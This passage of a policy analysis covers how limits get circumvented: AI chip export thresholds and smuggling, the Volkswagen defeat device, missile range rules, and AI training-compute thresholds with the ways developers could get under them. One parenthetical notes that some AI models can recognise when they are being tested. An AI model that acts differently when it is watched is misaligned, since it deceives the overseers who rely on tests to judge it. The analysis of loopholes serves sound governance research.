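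This makes the H20 poor for training but good for inference. A model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and for each one the chip may have to read all of the model's numbers from memory. If those numbers take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48. Serving a single user takes little arithmetic, so the H20 can answer faster despite having 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. Operators usually serve many users at once, which takes more arithmetic and reduces or reverses that advantage. Inference had also become more important since 2022, because newer models work through long chains of reasoning before they answer.

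Nvidia made a simpler change to the RTX 4090, a video game chip with a TPP of about 5,285. For China, it sold a version called the 4090D with 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,707. The rule exempts chips below 4,800 that the manufacturer has not "designed or marketed" for data centres, which is a purpose test like the one the Heatball sellers used. The bureau's rule is harder to get round than the European Commission's, because marketing alone can't exempt a chip that scores 4,800 or more.

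### Licences for the H200

In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which was then a listed parameter. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. That summer the government agreed to grant licences after all, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory.

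The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this into a rule in January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse licences for such chips, but they now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post on a data-centre company's blog, lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, and AMD's rival MI325X with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The bureau names both chips and seems to have set the limits to fit them, whereas in earlier rounds Nvidia had designed chips to fit the limits.

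The rule has several defences against another round of redesign. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a special version for China would not qualify. The exporter has to explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample it chooses from each shipment.

The January rule also limits quantity, which the earlier rules did not. A limit on each chip does not restrict how much computing power a country can buy, because a buyer can make up for weak chips by ordering more. Under the January rule, an exporter's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States, it could still apply to send 500,000 to China, which would have the arithmetic capacity of more than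 three million H20s. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, warns that sales on this scale would "dramatically improve China's capabilities".

### Smuggling and remote access

Smuggling restricted chips into China, unlike selling redesigned ones, already breaks the rules, so a better formula for TPP would not stop it. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. According to prosecutors, those involved replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips to China in 2024.

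Chinese companies could also use powerful chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in foreign data centres. Only data crosses the border, so a rule about shipments may not apply. The bureau already knew about this practice in 2023, and asked cloud companies for advice on how to respond.

Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting round the chip limits through data centres in third countries. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that since 19 November a data centre has needed a licence if it uses restricted chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under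 an American arms embargo.

EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H200s, for certain data-centre access. The threshold applies to the combined score of many chips rather than to each chip, much as the Kigali Amendment adds up the warming effect of different gases. Swapping strong chips for a larger number of weak ones therefore doesn't reduce the total.

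The same rule deals with smuggling by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would be diverted from those countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

### Cars that just pass

A limit can also lead manufacturers to design products that fall just on the favorable side of it. American car makers pay a "gas guzzler" tax that rises in steps as fuel economy falls. A car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon is exempt, but the tax on one rated at 22.4 is $1,000. The largest tax, $7,700, applies below 12.5 miles per gallon.

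Raising a car's fuel economy from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves about 30 gallons over 150,000 miles and lets the manufacturer avoid $1,000 in tax. A further improvement to 23.5 would save another 284 gallons but would not reduce the tax any further.

Economists call such a jump a notch. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) checked fuel-economy ratings for signs that manufacturers were responding to notches. If manufacturers ignored the notches, about as many cars should have landed just above each one as just below it. Instead, ratings clustered on the favourable side, and the economists concluded that manufacturers were manipulating them to qualify. They found the same behaviour around the cut-offs in mandatory fuel-economy labels, which round to a whole number, so that 22.5 becomes 23. No tax depends on these labels, so manufacturers apparently did this just to make their cars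 look slightly better to buyers.

The clustering comes from small changes to each car, such as different tyres, thinner oil or a gearbox adjustment, which can gain a few tenths of a mile per gallon and do save a little fuel. So it shows that manufacturers aim at cut-offs, but not that the tax failed. A much larger gap in the tax is that it doesn't apply to sport utility vehicles, minivans or pickup trucks, which were less common as family vehicles when Congress passed it in 1978.

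A tax that rose smoothly with fuel use would remove carmakers' reason to stop at 22.5 miles per gallon. Legislators can't always make a ban gradual in the same way, because it has to draw a line somewhere between legal and illegal products.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official test even though, on the road, they emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and lung disease. The test follows a fixed pattern of speeds while the car's wheels turn on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. It ran the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road.

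Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem in 2014 by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW tested the same way mostly complied. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models, and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

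This broke American law, which already banned "defeat devices", meaning equipment that weakens pollution controls in ordinary driving without a permitted reason. The drafters had foreseen this kind of cheating, but they had no routine road test that would have caught it.

European car makers could legally improve their results in official fuel tests by using low-resistance tyres and starting with a full battery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia tests, calculated that new European cars emitted about 9 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42 percent more in 2015. Much of the improvement in official figures over those years therefore did not occur on the road.

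The European Union added road tests for nitrogen oxides in 2017. At first it allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because portable instruments are less accurate and partly because many diesels could not have passed otherwise. Road tests are harder to game because the conditions vary, but two honest tests of the same car can now give different results. (Some AI models can also recognise when somebody is testing them.)

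### Range and payload

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an agreement among 35 countries to limit exports of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the MTCR's guidelines as an informal standard rather than a treaty. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) places the most sensitive systems in Category I, which includes any rocket or drone that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The negotiators chose 500 kilograms because a simple nuclear warhead weighs about that much.

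The Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is meant by Category I, Category II, and MTCR controlled missiles* explains that governments apply a strong presumption of denial to Category I exports. Category II includes missiles that can reach 300 kilometres only with a lighter payload, which governments consider case by case. These missiles are still on the list because, as the MTCR Handbook's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* points out, chemical and biological weapons don't have the minimum weight that nuclear weapons do.

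Range and payload are not independent, since a rocket with a lighter load goes faster and so flies further. The standard rocket equation gives a rough idea of how much. If a missile has an empty mass *m*, fuel *f*, payload *p* and exhaust speed *u*, its final speed and range are approximately

v = u × ln((m + f + p) ÷ (m + p)) − losses

range = v² ÷ g

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and the losses come from gravity and air resistance. Imagine a missile with an empty mass of 600 kilograms, 2,000 kilograms of fuel, an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second and losses of 500 metres per second.

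| Payload | Range |
|---|---|
| 700 kg | 275 km |
| 500 kg | 361 km |
| 300 kg | 489 km |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this missile as a 275-kilometre weapon, and a careless official might then classify it as outside both categories. But the buyer could remove 200 kilograms from the warhead and have a Category I missile.

The annex deals with this by requiring governments to take account of the ability to trade range against payload, and to base the range on what the design can do with full fuel on its best trajectory, whatever the operational restrictions. A software limit of 290 kilometres therefore makes no difference. For drones, the range is the one-way distance. Both rules depend on what the system can do rather than on its advertised specification, which makes them harder to get round, but an official has to calculate that capability from design data that the manufacturer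 holds.

Manufacturers still design missiles to stay just under both Category I limits. Russia's arms export agency has advertised the Iskander-E missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. The Russian army's version flies up to about 500 kilometres. If the export figures are accurate, the Iskander-E is outside Category I, but it might well fly more than 300 kilometres with a lighter warhead, which would put it in Category II.

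The limit has also caught products that its drafters didn't have in mind. Large surveillance drones can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, but they are slow and look more like aircraft than missiles. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. This loosened the guidelines by using speed, a parameter they didn't include, and no court could rule against the change because the regime is informal.

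### The range of the 9M729

A dispute about a single missile's range helped end one of the main nuclear arms treaties. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the furthest it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel.

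In 2014 the American government accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this. In January 2019 its officers showed journalists and diplomats a launcher and a missile container, and said the 9M729 could fly 480 kilometres. They said it was a version of an older missile, and that its heavier warhead gave it a slightly shorter range than the original.

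The treaty allowed either side to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In November 2018, the US intelligence director, Dan Coats, said Russia had used this exception to test the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, and had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. In this account, each test looked permissible on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile that could fly the longer distance.

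If Coats was right, Russia violated the treaty, because the definition depended on how far the missile could fly, not how far it flew in any one test. The wording was adequate, but nobody outside Russia could test a fully fuelled 9M729 to measure its range, and looking at a container reveals little about range. NATO sided with the United States, Russia continued to deny the charge, and the treaty ended in August 2019. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed to Reuters that Russia had used the missile against Ukraine. A second senior Ukrainian official, whom Reuters did not name, counted 23 launches since August 2025, and Reuters reported that one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its officials are not neutral witnesses, but if that distance is correct, it shows that the missile violated the treaty, six years after the treaty ended.

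American chip rules deal with this kind of doubt by putting the burden of proof on the seller. A factory that makes chips for another company may not know how well the finished product will perform, and a dishonest designer could give it false figures. The rules therefore presume that certain advanced chips are over the limit unless the government has approved the designer or someone can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster. A government can impose such a presumption on companies that need its licence, but Russia would probably not have signed a treaty that presumed its missiles were illegal.

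### Do leaky limits still slow anyone down?

The export limits had some effect despite the redesigned chips, because circumvention can be expensive. A developer needs almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, along with the electricity, buildings and cables to run them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

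Buyers lost little under the 2022 limits, because the H800 kept its arithmetic speed. The limits also gave Chinese companies time to stock up. The bureau had refused to delay the rule by six months because Chinese buyers could have used the time to acquire equipment and stockpile parts, but the A800 and H800 then stayed on sale for about a year. The 2023 limits cut the TPP of the best legal chip from 15,832 to 2,368, a far more serious loss for anyone training a large model.

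A fixed limit on chips also gets stricter in relative terms as technology improves. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100 and H200, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the H20 went from less than a sixth of the best American chip's TPP to about a fifteenth without any change in the rule. The ozone treaty's limits on named gases did not get stricter in this way as chemistry advanced.

The main objection is that such limits encourage the country they target to make its own chips. In response to the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Chinese companies have since invested heavily in alternatives. However, the Chinese government already wanted this before 2022 and has itself discouraged purchases from Nvidia, so the effect of the American rules is hard to isolate.

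Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the limits, so estimates of the delay are partly guesswork. IAPS's warning that selling H200s to China could dramatically improve its capabilities is indirect evidence that the delay was real, because better chips would help that much only if Chinese developers had been short of them. But the warning is a forecast, and it depends on how many licences American officials grant and how many chips Beijing lets its companies buy.

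## Limits on the computing power used to train AI

Limits on training compute apply to how developers use their hardware, while chip limits control which hardware they can buy. Governments have so far used training compute limits mainly to decide which developers must send them reports and carry out safety tests. Several proposed treaties would forbid training above the limit.

### Why lawmakers count operations

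People who fear dangerous models would rather limit what a model can do than the computing power used to train it. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

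Compute is much easier to predict. For most language models, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and the tokens are the words, or parts of words, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta knew both figures before it switched anything on.

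The count also gives some indication of how capable a model will be, because of regularities called scaling laws. As developers add compute, a model's errors in predicting text fall at a fairly steady rate, and its abilities tend to improve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists several more advantages, including that cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model, and that a high threshold leaves out small companies because compute is expensive. But the paper recommends using compute only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine, and the results would determine which safeguards each model needs.

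### The European threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer may still train and sell the model, but it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the presumption is wrong for its model.

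The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites a recital explaining that this covers activities meant to improve the model before release, including the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a second company could use just under 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. That is about as much compute as the AI Act treats as a sign of systemic risk in a model trained from scratch.

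In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government above a similar threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 now uses the same number.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that would forbid AI training based on how much computing power it uses. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later.

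| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model made before the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

(A technical body could grant exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.)

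The main ban is strict enough that nobody could lawfully train DeepSeek-V3 again, a model that was near the state of the art in 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, partly to allow for improvements in training methods. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the limit, and developers had released the weights (the trained parameters) of many of them. No treaty could take those weights back, which is why the draft separately limits further training of old models.

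Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. One bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, which suggests how little anyone knows about how much computing power makes training dangerous. The two proposals with the highest limit also restrict processing speed, one to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and the other to 10²⁰. At the faster speed, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take almost four months.

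A developer might choose a number format that lowers the total count of operations, so the MIRI draft counts either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

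The draft looks weaker against developers who split training into several runs. It limits each "training run", but its definition of that term has no explicit rule for adding up several runs on the same model. Under a literal reading, a developer could train a model through a long series of small runs, each below 10²² FLOP, without needing approval. Inspectors would probably treat an obvious series as one run, and the treaty's general ban on working towards superintelligence might cover it anyway, but it would be safer to add an explicit rule to the definition.

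### Training a model further

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that could let a developer produce a more capable model than one would expect from its compute count. The simplest is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10²⁴, each stage is below the European threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is above it.

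Because the Act's count is cumulative, that total probably crosses the European threshold. The American executive order was unclear on this point. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer could have started with a model at 10²⁵ FLOP and fine-tuned it without the added computing power being counted.

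Counting every bit of fine-tuning would be a nuisance. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024, and fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount that makes a measurable difference. In the scaling law they use, a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. They treat a 2 percent fall in error as the smallest reliable improvement, which requires multiplying compute by

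0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or adding 14.4 percent. They round this up and suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute.

The 15 percent figure is about general ability. Fine-tuning can improve a narrow skill with much less compute. Minerva, a Google model, became far better at mathematics after fine-tuning that took less than a tenth of its original training compute. If the harm that a ban is meant to prevent depends on one narrow skill, such as writing malicious software, 15 percent may be far too high.

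In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued against counting the computing power used for fine-tuning, because it was small compared with the initial training (about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of), developers fine-tuned constantly, and the scaling laws didn't cover it. Their argument has become weaker since then. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model makes scored attempts at tasks, has become more important relative to the initial training.

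DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further, mostly with reinforcement learning. Estimates put V3 at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴, or about a fifth more. The estimates are imprecise, but the increase was large enough to count under the 15 percent rule and too small to count under the Commission's one-third rule. If another company had done the same work on V3, it would have produced one of the best reasoning models of early 2025 without becoming the provider of a new model under the one-third rule.

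### Reusing and enlarging old models

A developer can also use less compute by having a new model learn from an old one. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher". Two related techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, use trained systems to speed up reinforcement learning, and the student can outperform its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. One kickstarted system matched a system trained from scratch in 9.6 times fewer steps. Reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when developers wanted to match the old system, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when they wanted to beat it.

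In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model, then trains the enlarged model, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. Estimates of the computing power saved range from 20 to 76 percent. The highest figure comes from an image classifier, and the same method saved 39 percent on one small language model and 60 percent on another.

Imagine a developer that wants a model which would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train from scratch.

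| Technique | Compute used | Above the EU threshold (10²⁵)? | Above the MIRI ban (10²⁴)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Expansion, saving 20% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Expansion, saving 76% | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |
| Reuse, saving 2 times | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Reuse, saving 10 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |

(The table counts only the new training. For expansion, the European total would probably also include the compute that went into the original model.)

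If the developer cuts its computing power tenfold, it uses less than a third of the European threshold but still three times the limit in the MIRI ban. To get under that limit through reuse alone, it would have to cut its computing power by a factor of more than 30.

That may be possible. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. But DistilBERT and its teacher were tiny by current standards. Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that their own estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure reductions in compute, so "up to ten times" is best taken as an order of magnitude.

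Reuse requires a developer to train a teacher model first. Under the European rules, that developer has duties if the teacher is above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a developer could train a large teacher, never release it and sell only the small student. Whether this gets round the rules depends on how carefully regulators check models that stay inside the company.

Under a worldwide ban, nobody could lawfully train new teacher models above the compute limit, but the old ones would still be available. Developers could therefore use distillation to put the abilities of 2025 models into models trained with much less compute. Distillation would be a slow way to surpass the 2025 models, because it saves less compute when the student has to beat its teacher. Inspectors would also have to approve training methods, so they could refuse distillation in runs above 10²² FLOP. A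 compute ban is therefore better at holding back new abilities than at stopping existing ones from spreading.

### Extra compute at inference

The fourth technique is to let a finished model use more compute on each question, which does not add to the training count. The model can, for example, reason for longer or make many attempts and pick the best. In one mathematics test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, ten times as many attempts helped about as much as five times the training compute. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about 100 times the training compute. For mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute.

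The philosopher Toby Ord turned such findings into a rule of thumb. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, counts in powers of ten:

effective compute = powers of ten in training + 0.7 × extra powers of ten at inference

Suppose a model is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and then given 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Its training compute would still be a tenth of the European threshold.

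Using extra inference has two practical limits. First, many ways of using it stop helping after a point, and a model from 2023 probably couldn't have made good use of 10,000 times more. Ord notes that companies have been raising that point quickly, and OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model. Second, extra inference has to be paid for again with every question, which is a serious problem for a company with millions of users but matters much less to somebody with a few very important questions.

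No regulator seems to have dealt with the use of computing power for inference rather than training. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) compared the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code. All three use training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference. Chip export limits do affect inference, because they restrict the hardware whatever its use. The MIRI draft deliberately lets people keep running old models. Scher and colleagues think that controlling inference would require more intrusive monitoring, and they admit that waiting too long could make their approach unworkable.

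Counting the computing power used for inference towards the limit would be awkward. As Ord points out, a training threshold identifies dangerous objects, but a threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model. A model could therefore cross the limit without being changed.

Developers can also use inference to train new models. They can run a model for a long time on each problem, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat the process. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go this way. The European count is better here because it includes compute used to generate training data.

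### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

A fixed threshold also weakens when nobody is trying to avoid it. Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so each year a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of ability. If a dangerous ability now takes more compute than a ban allows, the time until somebody can produce it legally is

years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

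where the gap is the compute needed today divided by the limit.

The yearly gain is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's estimate of 2 to 6 times. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times, based on the falling prices of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares older models with newer ones that match them using less compute. It finds gains of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but calls this method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a similar method and estimates 60 times.

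*The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its writer's best guess as 10 times a year when all training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still found that estimates from different sources disagreed by an order of magnitude.

The table applies the formula to an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

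| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until it takes 10²⁵ FLOP | Years until it takes 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 times | 0.6 | 1.2 |

If training efficiency improves 10 times a year, lowering a limit by a factor of ten keeps it effective for one extra year. At the slow end of the range, it adds only a little over three years. These numbers are the main reason the MIRI draft also restricts research into more efficient training, a restriction it describes as controversial and normally a bad idea. If such restrictions held the gain to 1.5 times a year, the hundredfold gap would last about 11 years.

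A compute ban might itself slow efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the historical gain came from a few changes that help large models far more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000 times, or about 2.7 times a year. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been as little as 20 times, or about 1.35 times a year. If a ban kept all models small, progress might be closer to the lower rate. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is a hundred million times below the limit in even the strictest proposed ban, so applying the result to such a ban is a large extrapolation.

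The tenfold yearly gain also shouldn't be multiplied by the tenfold saving from reuse, because the two probably overlap. The writer who guessed 10 times a year thinks much of the measured progress comes from better data, including data that other models wrote. The 2026 work mainly makes the general trend look faster than the threefold gain that earlier work often assumed. It doesn't supply better estimates for the separate techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos describe.

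### Hidden training

A developer could also break the rules and hide the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing regimes rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Governments can spot the largest data centres from their size and electricity use, but a developer might spread the training over many smaller sites.

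Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using groups of chips too small for any proposed registration rule to cover. The extra cost makes this unattractive at present, but that could change if governments became stricter. The estimate is based on a simulation that extends results from much smaller experiments.

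Rahman thinks that limiting internet speeds and monitoring internet traffic would probably fail. He has more faith in surprise inspections, ordinary intelligence work, registers that track chips, and rewards and protection for whistleblowers. He also recommends that registration rules for clusters take account of the chips' memory as well as their speed. He thinks governments could detect distributed training again by combining these measures.

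Training above the limit would violate the MIRI draft wherever the chips are. A clearer definition of training wouldn't help, because the difficulty is finding the culprit, as it was with the CFC-11 from eastern China.

### Does less compute mean less ability?

The main defence of compute thresholds is that a company that trains a smaller model to get under one has usually done what the ban was meant to achieve. Heim and Koessler argue that, for a given design and training method, using less compute produces a less capable model. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress by the whole field rather than circumvention by particular developers.

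Comparisons of models released together tend to support limits on training compute. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which share a basic design. The larger one took more compute and generally scores higher. Developers' spending also supports such limits, since companies would hardly pay for more compute if they could get the same results without it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020.

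The defence is weaker when the models come from different years. The smaller gpt-oss model took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, from 2020, and does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of the estimated compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier, and is the better model, yet only GPT-4 is above the European threshold. OpenAI's own progress doesn't follow training compute closely either. Epoch AI's estimates, which Rahman reproduces, put GPT-5 at about three times the compute of GPT-4, but most of the improvement must have come from something other than extra compute. GPT-5 also seems to have taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI released six months earlier.

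The computing power used to train a model is a roughly reliable guide to its capability only when comparing models made with the same methods at the same time. A developer can therefore build a more capable model while staying under a fixed threshold, either by waiting for methods to improve or by using methods that its competitors haven't discovered.

How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024, defends compute as a cheap first filter. It argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models, and that testing every model for dangerous abilities would ruin start-ups. A first filter can be useful despite some mistakes, because a regulator that tests a harmless model wastes only a little money, and one that misses a dangerous model may still catch it by other means. If the aim is to spot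 an ability when it first appears, it doesn't matter much that smaller models will have it two years later.

A ban meant to keep an ability out of the world is harder to make work, because it fails as soon as anyone reaches that ability below the limit. The estimates above suggest that this could happen within a few years. Such a ban therefore needs a limit that falls over time, restrictions on research, or both. Meanwhile, the number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and none above 10²⁶. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft put the number above 10²⁵ at about 30 in 2025, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have likely now passed 10²⁶. If the European threshold stays the same, it will cover more and more models that are no longer remarkable while missing better ones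 below it.

### Has anyone stayed under on purpose?

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, another essay from 2024, predicts that thresholds will encourage AI companies to avoid them. It compares them with American banking rules that get stricter as a bank grows. Those rules discourage growth, which banks generally want. AI companies, however, already want to use less compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

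The prediction is plausible, but the essay gives no example of a developer that deliberately stayed under a threshold. Neither do Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe what developers could do. DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b are both below 10²⁵ FLOP, but this is weak evidence that their developers were avoiding a threshold, because DeepSeek was short of advanced chips and OpenAI built its model to run on a single advanced chip.

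The method that Sallee and Slemrod used on cars could in principle show whether developers are aiming to stay just under the European threshold. If they are, an unusual number of models should fall just below 10²⁵ FLOP. In practice, there are too few large models for this test, and most of the compute figures are outsiders' estimates that could easily be wrong by more than the width of any cluster.

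Developers have also had little to gain so far from avoiding the rules. Complying with the European duties costs little compared with training a leading model, and a company that crosses the threshold can still sell its product. An outright ban would give developers a much stronger motive, so their behaviour under today's rules is a poor guide to how they would respond to a ban.

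## Bans on what an AI system can do

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so some legislators would rather ban specific abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Other bills in Congress and California go less far, using capabilities to decide which models need scrutiny or how fast developers may improve them. By early December 2026, none of these bills had become law.

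### Definitions in the bills

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, define artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it meets either description:

- It "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks".
- It has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the American government.

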